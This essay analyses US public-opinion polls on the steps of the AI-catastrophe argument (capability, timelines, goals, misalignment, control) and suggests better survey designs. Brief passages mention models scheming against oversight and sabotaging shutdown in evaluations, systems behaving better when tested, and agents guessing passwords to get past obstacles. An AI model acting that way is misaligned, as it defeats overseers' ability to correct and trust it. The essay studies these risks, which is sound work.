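These questions are ten years old, but they still suit our purpose better than those in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, because most of them ask people to suppose that the earlier steps are true. The ratings are therefore close to conditional ones. For example, a reader who thought human-level AI was impossible could still say that a hostile superintelligence would win if one existed.

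Alexander treated the questions as a chain of claims and concluded that the weak links were "near-term human-level AI and fast takeoff". Fast takeoff here means that AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within one year. He found this encouraging, since the argument doesn't strictly depend on either claim, and he had expected more opposition to the idea that people would lose a war with a superintelligent AI.

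The changes after reading were small, and they are weak evidence of which step was easiest to move. Overall concern about AI risk rose by half a point, and about two thirds of that effect remained a month later. The four essays about AI emphasized different steps, but Alexander found little evidence that any of them did better than the others on any particular question. He suggested that people who become more worried in general may raise all their ratings. If so, the gain of 0.4 on hostility doesn't show that anyone found the case for hostility especially convincing.

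We can still estimate roughly what the changes would imply for the conclusion if we assume that a rating of 1 means no chance, 10 means certainty, and the points between them are evenly spaced. The probabilities of human-level AI by 2100, superintelligence within 30 years, hostility and defeat then multiply to about 14 percent before reading and 17 percent after. The change in the hostility rating contributed most to that increase, multiplying the result by 1.07, compared with 1.05 for defeat and 1.04 for human-level AI. Hostility was not one of the two steps that Alexander called weak. The conversion is very rough because, as one of his readers complained, the ends of the scale were marked only "very unlikely" and "very likely", so a 1 could have meant anything from about 14 percent down to zero.

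Part of the change may also have had nothing to do with the arguments. Another reader counted how many people had moved toward the argument after each essay, and found 62 to 64 percent for the four essays about AI and 50 percent for the placebo. The real essays still raised concern significantly more than the placebo did, but many people seem to have given higher answers the second time regardless of what they had read. Someone else suspected that readers were being polite to a blogger they liked.

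### Whether timing and speed were the weak links

Alexander's conclusion about the weak links depends on the ratings people gave before reading, so the problems with the placebo don't affect it, but it has other weaknesses.

Fast takeoff got a low rating largely because the question set a deadline of one year. Anything that happens within one year also happens within 30, so a consistent person can't rate the one-year question higher than the 30-year one. If Alexander had asked about ten years, the average would presumably have fallen between 4.8 and 7.3, perhaps above the 6.4 for hostility, and he might have called hostility a weak link. Likewise, a later date would have raised the average for human-level AI "before 2100". The questions about hostility and defeat had no deadline. A deadline makes sense in a question about timelines, but the date chosen affects how that step compares with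 steps that have none.

One participant also explained that he had given the one-year question a low rating even though he expected a fast takeoff. He thought the rapid phase might begin only well above human ability, and that reaching that level could take more than a year. So he wasn't rejecting the claim that Alexander took the rating to measure.

A more serious problem is that the figures are averages over all the readers, many of whom were already worried, so they don't show what the unworried ones doubted. Even an average over skeptics alone could be misleading. Suppose half the skeptics rate capability at 10 percent and control at 90, the other half do the reverse, and everyone rates misalignment at 45. The averages are 50, 50 and 45, so misalignment looks like the weakest step, although nobody rated it lowest.

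The questions also left out goal-directedness, which some readers found hardest to accept. In the first comment under the invitation, a participant discussed the essay's example of a machine whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips. He found it "violently counterintuitive" to call such a machine superintelligent. Another reader asked how an AI with the job of running a paperclip factory would ever get the idea of stealing money, manipulating people and defending itself, and how it could do all this before anyone noticed. On Alexander's questionnaire, these objections about where an AI's aims come from and whether people would have time to react could appear only as a low rating for "hostile". That is a poor name for the step, because an AI that pursues paperclips has no hostility toward anyone, and a person who thinks machines can't hate might give a low rating without disputing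 misalignment.

A few answers support the earlier point that people can accept the steps and still not care much. A reader who searched the data found four participants who gave the maximum rating to human-level AI this century, to AI hostility and to a human defeat, but rated their concern at 1 or 2. Four people out of 3,000 are too few to show a trend, and one commenter suggested that some of them may trust that clever people are working on the problem.

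Blog readers are also a poor stand-in for the public. About 60 percent of the participants already had at least a fairly good knowledge of the debate about AI risk, and only about 2 percent had never heard of it. In January 2017, Alexander surveyed 5,500 of his readers about themselves. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), their average age was 30.6, and their average self-reported score on the SAT, the US college admission test, was 1472 out of 1600, though people with low scores may have skipped that question. About 100 workers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, reported an average SAT score of 1272 in a similar survey.

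The participants closest to ordinary people were the 38 percent with only "a little familiarity" with AI risk, though they too read long blog posts for pleasure and had volunteered to read another. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for all participants, a difference Alexander did not consider large. He didn't report their ratings for the separate steps.

Finally, the experiment is from 2016, when no chatbot could hold a sensible conversation. Alexander's readers gave human-level AI by 2100 an average rating of 5.7, just above the middle of the scale. By the autumn of 2025, about half of the US adults in the Bryson Gillette poll expected superhuman AI within five years. Timelines may well have been the step that Alexander's readers doubted most, but skeptics may now doubt a different step most.

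### What a better survey would ask

No survey of the general public from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask the same people to rate each step assuming the earlier ones are true. The most recent studies mostly ask about the conclusion, as the Quinnipiac University Poll did in September 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard book talk only for the overall risk and their opinion of the CAIS statement. Research on specialists has the same gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* criticizes earlier surveys of AI experts for not examining the beliefs behind their skepticism.

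A survey that filled the gap would need questions like these, each answered from 0 to 100 percent or with "I can't say".

| Step | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Capability | How likely is it that AI will ever match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks? |
| Timelines | Suppose it will. How likely is it that this happens within 20 years? |
| Goal-directedness | Suppose such AI exists 20 years from now. How likely is it that some systems will make plans and carry them out by themselves, whether or not they feel anything? |
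| Misalignment | Suppose they do. How likely is it that at least one powerful system will pursue something its makers did not want? |
| Uncontrollability | Suppose one does. How likely is it that people will fail to correct it or switch it off in time to prevent a catastrophe? |

Questions about extinction and priority would follow, so that people who accept all five steps could still disagree with the CAIS statement.

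Small choices in the wording affect people's answers. The question about goal-directedness gives a date because people may think that AI arriving in 2200 would be safer than AI arriving in 2046, and we wouldn't otherwise know which they had in mind. The words "at least one" make the misalignment question easier to accept, since a single bad system among thousands is enough, but they make the next question harder to accept, because defeating a single bad system sounds easy. If the misalignment question said "most systems", some of the doubt would move from control to misalignment without anyone changing their opinion. The researchers could measure this effect by giving each version to a random half of the sample.

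Splitting respondents into random halves would also help researchers detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. One half could rate the statement that AI will surpass people, and the other half the statement that it never will. If 60 percent of each half called its statement likely, the total would be 120 percent, and researchers would know that acquiescence was inflating the ratings. The clashing answers in the Yahoo/YouGov survey are only weak evidence of this, because its two predictions are not exact opposites.

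Carlsmith's worry about people who fail to imagine the earlier premises being true applies here too. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 10 percent thought it "not likely at all" that AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and some of them would probably refuse to imagine such a machine. That is a reason to offer "I can't say" as an answer and to report the people who choose it separately. It also helps to ask each person for the overall chance of a catastrophe and compare it with the product of their separate ratings. If the product is much lower, the person may not have supposed that the earlier steps were true when rating the later ones.

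Still, a supposition can be short. Kestin and Soares added one in brackets after their question about risk, telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They believe this may have made the estimates higher than in an earlier survey without the clause, so people seem to have taken some notice of it. But their audience had come to Harvard for a talk on AI and extinction, and was probably more used to hypothetical questions than most people.

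Asking about the early steps might also influence answers to the later ones. YouGov has some reassuring evidence. In one poll, it asked how likely AI was to surpass human intelligence before asking how concerned people were about AI. A second poll, of 1,000 US adult citizens, dropped the intelligence question and made other changes, but found about the same level of concern. This comparison covers only one question, and concern may be steadier than an estimate of likelihood, so a new survey should still ask some people for their overall estimate first.

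The researchers should then find each skeptic's lowest rating and count how often each step receives it, which avoids the problem with averages. If a quarter of adults are skeptics, a sample of 2,000 would include about 500 of them, and the sampling error on a share near 30 percent would be about four points either way. That is precise enough to tell a leading step from a distant second, but not from a close one. Alexander has already published the individual answers of his participants, who were readers of one blog in 2016, so anyone could select those who had little concern about AI and count their lowest ratings.

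## Doubts about whether and when AI will surpass people

A person who doubts that AI will surpass people may think it never will, or only that it will take a very long time. If AI never matches people at most intellectual tasks, the argument fails at its capability step, and nobody needs to discuss such an AI's goals or how to switch it off. If AI matches people in eighty years, the remaining question is when to start preparing.

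The objections "never" and "not yet" depend on different evidence. A machine that did most intellectual work as well as people would refute "never". Failures today can't prove "never", because we would expect the same failures from a technology that is halfway to success. "Not yet" is a claim about speed, so it depends on how fast AI has improved and whether that pace will continue.

People who say AI will never surpass human intelligence may still be afraid of it. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, 61 percent called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence and 53 percent called it likely that AI will destroy humanity, so at least 14 percent said both. A columnist at Android Central, a technology website, insisted that "machinery is not intelligent" but thought AI could still lead humanity toward extinction because people tend to wreck everything. He fears what people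 will do with AI, so his fear doesn't depend on the capability step.

Pollsters often ask only how AI compares with people now, so their results don't distinguish "never" from "not yet". Someone who answers that AI is worse might expect it to overtake people next year, in a century or never.

### How people rate AI today

In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens how AI's thinking compares with that of various people, and how AI compares with people at answering three kinds of question. YouGov had asked several weeks earlier, in a poll for The Economist, how AI's thinking and reasoning compare with those of "humans".

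| Comparison | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, against the average person (July) | 33% | 29% |
| Thinking, against the average college professor (July) | 30% | 29% |
| Questions that need factual knowledge (July) | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning (July) | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that need creativity (July) | 25% | 37% |
| Thinking and reasoning, against humans (May–June) | 17% | 43% |

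Americans are divided on whether AI already thinks as well as people do, and they are most doubtful about its creativity. But the share who call AI better at thinking nearly doubles between the two polls, probably because of the wording, since AI can't have improved that much in under two months. "The average person" suggests someone ordinary, while "humans" may bring to mind Einstein, or everything people have achieved together.

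The July answers also depend on what respondents think of the people in the comparison. Respondents who called AI better at thinking than the average person outnumbered those who called it worse by 4 percentage points. The gap was 13 points when the comparison was with Democrats and 15 when it was with Republicans. Those two parties include much of the population, so the three results are hard to reconcile if respondents were soberly judging ability. YouGov found that people were especially harsh about the other party, and some were probably using the comparison to insult their opponents.

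Some of the more doubtful ratings look out of date given AI's progress in 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April, when the survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) began. The median member of the public expected the record to reach 3 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the experts'.

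METR's result is good evidence that AI can do complex reasoning, but weaker evidence about how well it can do other work. Programming is easier to train AI on because a computer can run a program to check whether it works. No similar check exists for comforting a grieving patient. Someone can therefore accept METR's result and still doubt that AI will match people at *most* intellectual tasks.

### What people expect within ten years

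A pollster can separate "not yet" from longer-lasting doubts by asking about the same task twice, once for today and once for the future. YouGov (2025) did this in August 2025, asking 1,122 adult citizens to compare AI with people who do each task professionally.

| Task | AI is worse now | AI will be worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 22% | 14% |
| Creating software | 27% | 19% |
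| Conducting scientific research | 39% | 27% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 32% |
| Writing news articles | 46% | 35% |
| Driving cars | 54% | 42% |
| Conducting therapy | 58% | 51% |

On all ten tasks for which YouGov asked about both the present and ten years from now, most of the doubt remains. The share who expect AI to be worse than people in ten years is 64 to 90 percent of the share who call it worse now. For scientific research, the share falls from 39 to 27 percent, and the 12-point drop represents people who expect AI to catch up within ten years (or who became unsure). The remaining 27 percent might expect AI to catch up in thirty years or never, and we can't tell which from a question about the next ten years.

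People were also doubtful about some tasks that would matter a great deal in a takeover. Forty-seven percent expected that in ten years AI would be worse than professionals at running a business, while 37 percent expected it to be at least as good. For complex ethical decisions, 58 percent expected it to be worse, though that figure may include people who think a machine shouldn't make such decisions however well it reasons.

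These answers are surprising next to the Bryson Gillette poll of two months later, in which 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five years. Such an AI could surely run a business, yet 12 points fewer accepted the much weaker claim that AI could do that one task within ten years. The samples were different, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance. People seem more willing to believe in superhuman AI in general than in a machine doing a job they can picture.

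### Whether the capability objection has weakened

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Rethink Priorities asked US adults how likely AI is to eventually become more intelligent than people. From 2,444 responses, it estimated that 67 percent of adults thought this at least moderately likely, including 40 percent who thought it at least highly likely, and that 15 percent thought it not at all likely.

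Two and a half years later, 64 percent in the Yahoo/YouGov poll called it likely that AI will manage every intellectual task that people can do, and 67 percent in the Bryson Gillette poll expected superhuman AI. These figures are close to the earlier one despite AI's enormous progress in between, but the three questions were worded differently, which could easily hide a real change of five or ten points.

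Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has better evidence because it compares answers to the same questions in 2023 and 2026. The share who say AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Almost all of the shift was toward saying that AI is about as good as people, rather than better. Ratings of AI's hiring recommendations hardly changed. The share who say AI is better rose for only one task, helping students with homework, from 26 to 29 percent.

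The objection that AI can't do what people do has weakened a little, but much more slowly than AI has improved. In a YouGov poll from May, 51 percent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Çelebi, 2026). Some may have raised their expectations without changing their opinion of what AI can do today. Others may judge AI by what they have used themselves. In YouGov's July poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never do to call it better than humans at all three kinds of question. Heavy users may have seen newer systems, or people who think highly of AI may use it more.

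### The dates people give

People asked when advanced AI will arrive typically expect it soon. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults for the Sentience Institute, a research organization that runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys. They asked how many years it would take for someone to create the first "artificial general intelligence", the first "human-level AI" and the first "artificial superintelligence". Other AIMS questions ask when AI will be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) summarize the AIMS forecasts as two to five years for each of these three kinds of AI and for sentient AI.

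In the 2023 survey, the researchers deliberately left the three terms undefined, so a respondent who had just tried ChatGPT could have taken "human-level AI" to mean something that writes like a person. They also excluded everyone who answered "never" when they calculated the median forecast. Suppose seven people answer 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 10 and 20 years, and three others say never. The median of the seven is 5 years, but counting "never" as later than 20 years raises the median of all ten to 7.5. The published medians therefore describe the expectations of people who accept that such AI will come, and leave out those with the strongest capability objection.

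Survey respondents have also predicted an early date when given a careful definition, so undefined terms can't be the whole explanation for early dates. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2019 report, Americans read a description of machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, and gave a 54 percent chance of such machines within ten years. This was before ChatGPT, so their estimate can't have come from using a good chatbot.

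People give later dates when asked other questions. The polling company Public First found that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56 percent a year earlier. In the spring 2026 forecasting survey, the median member of the public expected AI to first succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time in 2037, while the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. A superintelligent AI could do such tasks easily, so if the public really expected superintelligence within five years, its forecast for these tasks should have been earlier than 2037.

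The dates people give for AI surpassing humans probably depend heavily on how a question describes the AI, and many respondents may never have thought about a date before. A skeptic who says "not for a century" in one survey might give a much earlier date in another, so it is risky to call the public's timelines short or long.

Beliefs about sentience also make poll answers about AI's capability harder to interpret. In the nationally representative part of the 2024 AIMS survey, 17 percent of respondents said that sentient robots or AIs already exist, and 25 percent said that they could never exist. People who treat sentience and intelligence as the same thing may answer "never" to a question about capability because they believe machines will never really feel.

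### Longer horizons and worry

If skeptics doubted an AI catastrophe mainly because they thought it was far off, many should change their answer when a pollster asks about a longer period. From an April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent thought so within 50 years.

At least 59 percent of the people who take extinction seriously within 50 years don't expect it within 10, so time clearly matters to them. But extending the period from 10 years to 50 only reduced the share of all respondents who thought extinction less than moderately likely from 91 percent to 78 percent.

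Most of the remaining skeptics accept the capability step. Overall, 67 percent of adults thought AI at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. Even if that included all 22 percent who took extinction seriously, the other 45 points must have come from skeptics, so at least 58 percent of skeptics held this view. Only 15 percent of adults thought superior machine intelligence not at all likely, so at most 19 percent of skeptics could have firmly rejected the capability step.

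These bounds are more informative than those from the Yahoo/YouGov totals, but they need careful interpretation. The question about intelligence had no deadline, so some people may have expected smarter machines only after the 50 years. Others may have found every step fairly plausible and still called extinction only "slightly likely", because small doubts about each step can add up to a large one.

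The sample also came from Prolific. When Pauketat and colleagues ran the AIMS survey on both Prolific and a nationally representative panel in 2024, Prolific users saw less threat from AI, and differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not explain the gap. Rethink Priorities adjusted its sample to match the population, but that may not have corrected for this gap. If the true share who take extinction seriously were 30 percent, and beliefs about capability were the same, at least 53 percent of skeptics would still accept that AI may well surpass people.

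A more recent result supports the same conclusion. In the poll from May and June 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Half disagreed and 22 percent agreed. The claim assumes that someone builds it, so doubting that anyone can is not a good reason to disagree.

It is less clear whether people who expect advanced AI soon are more worried. The best test would compare the worries of people who give early and late dates, but the available evidence is less direct. Rethink Priorities found that worrying about AI in daily life was most strongly connected with expecting AI to do more harm than good, then with expecting extinction within 50 years, and then with believing that AI will surpass human intelligence. Women were more doubtful than men that AI will surpass people, but more supportive of a pause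 in AI research.

Changes over time also suggest that people's views of AI's abilities are weakly connected to their views of its harm. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023 and, after a dip, 39 percent in 2026, even though fewer people in 2026 rated AI as worse than humans at various tasks.

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do and is less hopeful about its effects. About 58 percent of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. But the public also considers a disaster less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median member of the public gave a 35 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave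 62 percent. Experts therefore expect faster progress, more benefit and a higher chance of disaster, but they differ from the public in many other ways, and their expectation of faster progress may have little to do with their other forecasts.

### From "not yet" to "not now"

Many skeptics who wrote that AI isn't yet dangerous concluded that we needn't worry about it now. That follows only if a warning comes before the danger, people act on it, enough time remains to prepare, and starting earlier would bring too little benefit to justify the effort.

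It is reasonable to expect a warning before AGI arrives. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that if a major harmful event happens by 2050, there is an even chance that it will happen by 2035. In the institute's earlier survey, which defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, the median expert expected it in 2050, if it comes this century. On those dates, people would have about fifteen years between the harmful event and AGI.

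But the same experts gave a 38 percent chance that no such event will happen by 2050. They thought the most likely events were cyberattacks and errors in systems that run critical infrastructure. A power cut caused by faulty software might lead to better rules for power stations without teaching anyone how to control an AI with its own aims. The warning could also come late. The METR record doubled between 20 April and 8 May 2026 because one new model was much better than its predecessors, and someone watching the previous record would have had less than three weeks' notice.

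Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Governments can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But Anthropic had already released them, and a suspension after release would be too late for a model that was dangerous from the first day. The public is not especially confident either. According to the Future of Life Institute, around half of respondents to the Bryson Gillette poll expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards".

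The premise about preparation time is the easiest to overlook, because AGI can have a real chance of arriving early even when the average forecast is distant. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does arrive, a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, which makes the overall chance by 2039 roughly 20 percent. Suppose that making such systems safe takes thirteen years. If the work starts at the end of 2026, AGI has about a one in five chance of coming first. If the work starts eleven years later, it finishes in 2050, and the chance rises to two in five. Someone who believes that AGI is most likely decades away can therefore still have a good reason to start the safety work now.

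The best argument for waiting is that early work may be wasted. A committee that wrote safety rules in 1984 would have been thinking of programs with hand-written rules, and little of its advice would apply to a chatbot. Later researchers will have better systems to study and a clearer idea of what can go wrong. This argument is strongest against expensive measures that are hard to reverse, such as stopping AI development for decades. It is weaker against research on testing and controlling AI, which costs little by comparison and which people may need in order to recognize a warning when it comes.

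## Doubts that AI could have its own aims or escape control

Someone can expect AI to surpass people within ten years and still not fear it if they believe a computer "only does what it is programmed to do". Skeptics gave versions of this reason in 2023, mostly under the "control" theme. The claim can mean that an AI has no goals, that it has only the goals its makers chose, or that its makers can always correct it. Pollsters have asked often about control, sometimes about minds and intentions, and very rarely about goals that nobody meant an AI to have.

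### What people think a chatbot does

In an August 2025 poll for the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a question. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, worked out the results from the published data.

| What the chatbot is doing | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
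| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

The correct answer is that it guesses words, so 72 percent were wrong. Regular users of chatbots did no better than the rest. On a separate question about how AI learns to write, 33 percent thought that programmers had written down the rules. For anyone who imagines a database, a script or a list of rules, "it only does what it is programmed to do" is almost literally true. A library catalog has no plans, however large it grows. (The Searchlight Institute's views on AI policy hardly matter for these questions, since they have correct answers.)

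Skeptics who deny that AI could have goals don't necessarily misunderstand the technology. Learning that a chatbot guesses words rather than looking them up wouldn't give them much reason to change their minds, because both sound equally harmless. Even a computer scientist who could describe the mechanism perfectly might still insist that a machine that guesses words can't have goals.

People can misunderstand how AI works and still fear it. Two months after the Searchlight poll, 53 percent of adults in the Yahoo/YouGov poll said AI was likely to destroy humanity. If both samples represent the same public, at least 25 percent of Americans are wrong about how a chatbot answers and also think AI is likely to destroy humanity. Some of them may have been thinking of future machines, or of people who misuse AI. The Searchlight data are public and include attitudes toward AI, so anyone could check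 whether the people who chose "database" worry less than the others.

People's doubts may depend more on which kind of AI they picture than on how they think it works. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Asked which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, 29 percent mentioned chatbots and 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction. A basic chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one. An AI agent, which works through a long task by itself, is a much better example of what the goal-directedness step describes. Someone who pictures only a chatbot may reject that step because they are thinking of a kind of AI that the argument isn't about.

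### Feelings and goals

Many people who doubt that AI could have goals say that it isn't conscious, as skeptics did under the "not capable" theme in 2023. The general public thinks AI is unlikely to be conscious today. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that some AI system has subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The public's median estimates were 5 percent for the present, 30 percent by 2034 and 60 percent by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1, 25 and 70 percent.

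These answers don't tell us whether people think AI could pursue goals, because a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of explaining behavior, and all three can be right about the same chess program at once. An engineer can explain its move by the currents in a chip (the physical stance), and a salesperson can explain it by what the program is for (the design stance). But someone playing against it does best to assume that it is trying to win (the intentional stance), and to expect that if one attack is blocked, it will look for another. The goal-directedness step requires only that AI systems behave this way in a much larger setting than a chess game.

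If someone thinks that goals require consciousness, their doubt about conscious AI limits how likely they can consider a catastrophe. If they give conscious AI a 30 percent chance by 2034, they can't consistently give more than 30 percent to an AI with goals by that date. Suppose they then become convinced that a machine can pursue goals without feeling anything, and raise their estimate for goal-directed AI from 30 to 90 percent. Because the steps are multiplied together, their estimate of a catastrophe would triple, even though they still thought conscious AI just as unlikely.

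Some results from Dreksler and colleagues suggest that the public links consciousness to ability and danger more closely than researchers do, although they didn't ask whether goals require consciousness. Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think so about any task on the list. Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, while 14 percent disagreed. Among researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed. People who agreed may still accept the catastrophe argument, because they can think consciousness makes AI more dangerous without thinking that unconscious AI is safe.

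Other evidence suggests that people can tell feelings and goals apart when a survey lists them separately. In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,099 US adults to what extent large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have each of 14 capacities. Answers about "seeking power", "having their own motivations" and "deciding their own goals" tended to go together, while answers about "having feelings" and "experiencing emotions" formed a separate group. This shows that the question about goals means something different to people from the question about feelings, but not how many people think that language models have goals.

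People's beliefs about an AI's mind also change quite easily. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos, or none, in November 2024. The videos, based on Dennett's three stances, presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated how far the models have 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The companion video group gave higher ratings than the others, and the researchers found the same effect nine months later with 604 people. The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs, perhaps because most people already thought of AI as a machine or a tool.

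However, persuading skeptics that AI has a mind might not make them more afraid of it. In the 2023 survey by Pauketat and colleagues, people who saw more of a mind in language models tended to see less risk to humanity from AI. One explanation is that people who like chatbots both see minds in them and trust them. Another is that the survey's measure of "mind" included being friendly and upholding human values, which people would find reassuring. To learn how believing that AI has goals affects people's fear of it, researchers would need to analyze the items on goals and power separately from those on friendliness and human values.

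### Whether a word-guesser can want anything

A careful skeptic can argue, without relying on claims about consciousness, that an AI's "goals" are a figure of speech, as when people say that water wants to run downhill. On this view, animals have drives because creatures without them died out, and nothing comparable has shaped a language model. The model computes a likely next word, stops when the text is complete and does nothing until the next request. If it writes a plan to take over a factory, it has produced the kind of text that people write about such plans.

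The reply is that the effects of predicting words depend on where the words go. Developers connect language models to other software, so a predicted word can be part of a command that sends an email or deletes a file. They also train models partly by rewarding completed tasks, which favors systems that find a way around obstacles. Unlike water behind a dam, an agent that can't open a file may look for a copy, guess the password or ask somebody for it.

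This reply is convincing, but it shows only that AI systems can pursue a task while they are working on it. The catastrophe argument needs aims that are broad enough or last long enough to bring an AI into conflict with people. A skeptic can accept that an agent will work persistently for six hours to repair a program and still doubt that it will pursue anything afterward. That objection is much narrower than "it only does what it is programmed to do", and the available polls include no question about it.

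### Bad aims, or people with bad aims

An AI that helps a criminal empty bank accounts may be doing what its user asked. Someone who fears such crime is worried about people, and may never have considered whether an AI could have a goal its makers didn't want. Polls often don't separate these two concerns. For example, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (Guskin, 2026) reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Some of those respondents were surely thinking of human hackers with better tools, and others of AI that breaks in by itself.

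When people explain in their own words why they distrust AI, the main reasons do not include AI having its own aims. The polling company Civiqs surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, and two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. According to Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), their main reasons were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. Some people who cited too little control may have been thinking of an AI that pursues its own aims, but they could equally have meant control over the companies.

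Other polls come closer to misalignment without quite reaching it.

- According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The words "on their own" exclude a criminal who gives the orders, but not a malfunction.
- The University of Wisconsin–Madison found that 69.5 percent of Americans expect the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. An unintended outcome doesn't require an unintended goal. A system that gives wrong doses because of an error in its data does harm without aiming at anything.
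- Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, reports that three quarters of Americans think AI is incapable of making ethical decisions. That might be a reason to expect AI to behave badly, or it might express the belief that AI doesn't make decisions at all.
- In a reader survey by a news site, California Insider's *Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 73 percent believed that advanced AI will produce other AI systems that people don't directly control. That is a belief about control rather than aims, and the readers of one site who choose to answer a survey about AI may be very different from the public.

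The Wisconsin result also shows that people can hold the everyday objection and still fear accidents. In the same research, 41.5 percent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11 percent believed both that AI only follows instructions and that it will do unintended harm. These views are compatible, because people often give instructions without thinking through the results.

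A pollster could separate these fears by describing the same harm with different causes. Respondents might separately rate the chances of a week-long national power cut caused by criminals using AI to attack the grid, by a mistake made by an AI running the grid, and by an AI pursuing a goal that its makers never gave it. A skeptic who rejects misalignment in particular would rate only the last as very unlikely. Without questions like these, we can't say whether people accept the misalignment step or have rarely thought about it.

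Pollsters ask much more about the aims of the people who make AI than about the aims of AI itself, and the public is suspicious of those people. In a May 2026 poll of US adults, CBS News (2026) found that 78 percent thought AI companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power. But 71 percent thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49 percent believed both. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, reports that people in the Bryson Gillette poll preferred to have international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientists, rather than AI companies, decide how advanced AI develops.

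This suspicion could make people either more or less receptive to the misalignment step. Someone who thinks companies are greedy may expect them to rush and build systems with faults they don't understand. But someone else may conclude that the companies are the whole problem, and that an AI with honest owners would be safe. That person could be very worried about AI and still reject the misalignment step completely.

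### Whether makers would notice the wrong goal

Skeptics also have a good commercial argument against misalignment. Customers pay for systems that do what they ask. A company whose AI pursues something else will lose business and face lawsuits, so it has every reason to find and fix the fault. It can also test a system millions of times before selling it. Elevator makers had similar reasons to remove faults, and most people now ride elevators without worrying.

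The argument works well for faults that show up in tests, but an AI system, unlike an elevator, might behave better when it is being inspected. In Carlsmith's example of a system that learns to avoid only detectable lies, the test results would improve while the fault remained. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) cites controlled evaluations in which leading models have already schemed against oversight and sabotaged instructions to shut down.

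A skeptic can answer that these examples show testing at its best, since researchers set out to provoke bad behavior and found it. But we would know only about the cases somebody caught even if many others had gone undetected. How reassuring the tests are depends on how well a future system could recognize that it was being tested, and neither side can measure that yet.

### Who people trust to keep control

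The clearest evidence on trust in developers comes from a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute. Among US adults with an opinion, 27 percent trusted the creators of an AI to maintain control of its current and future versions, and 23 percent trusted AI companies to put safety over profits. The institute has no simple interest in making the public look frightened, because it studies moral concern for AI systems as well as fear of them, and its researchers warn that publicity about the dangers could make people less willing to treat AIs well.

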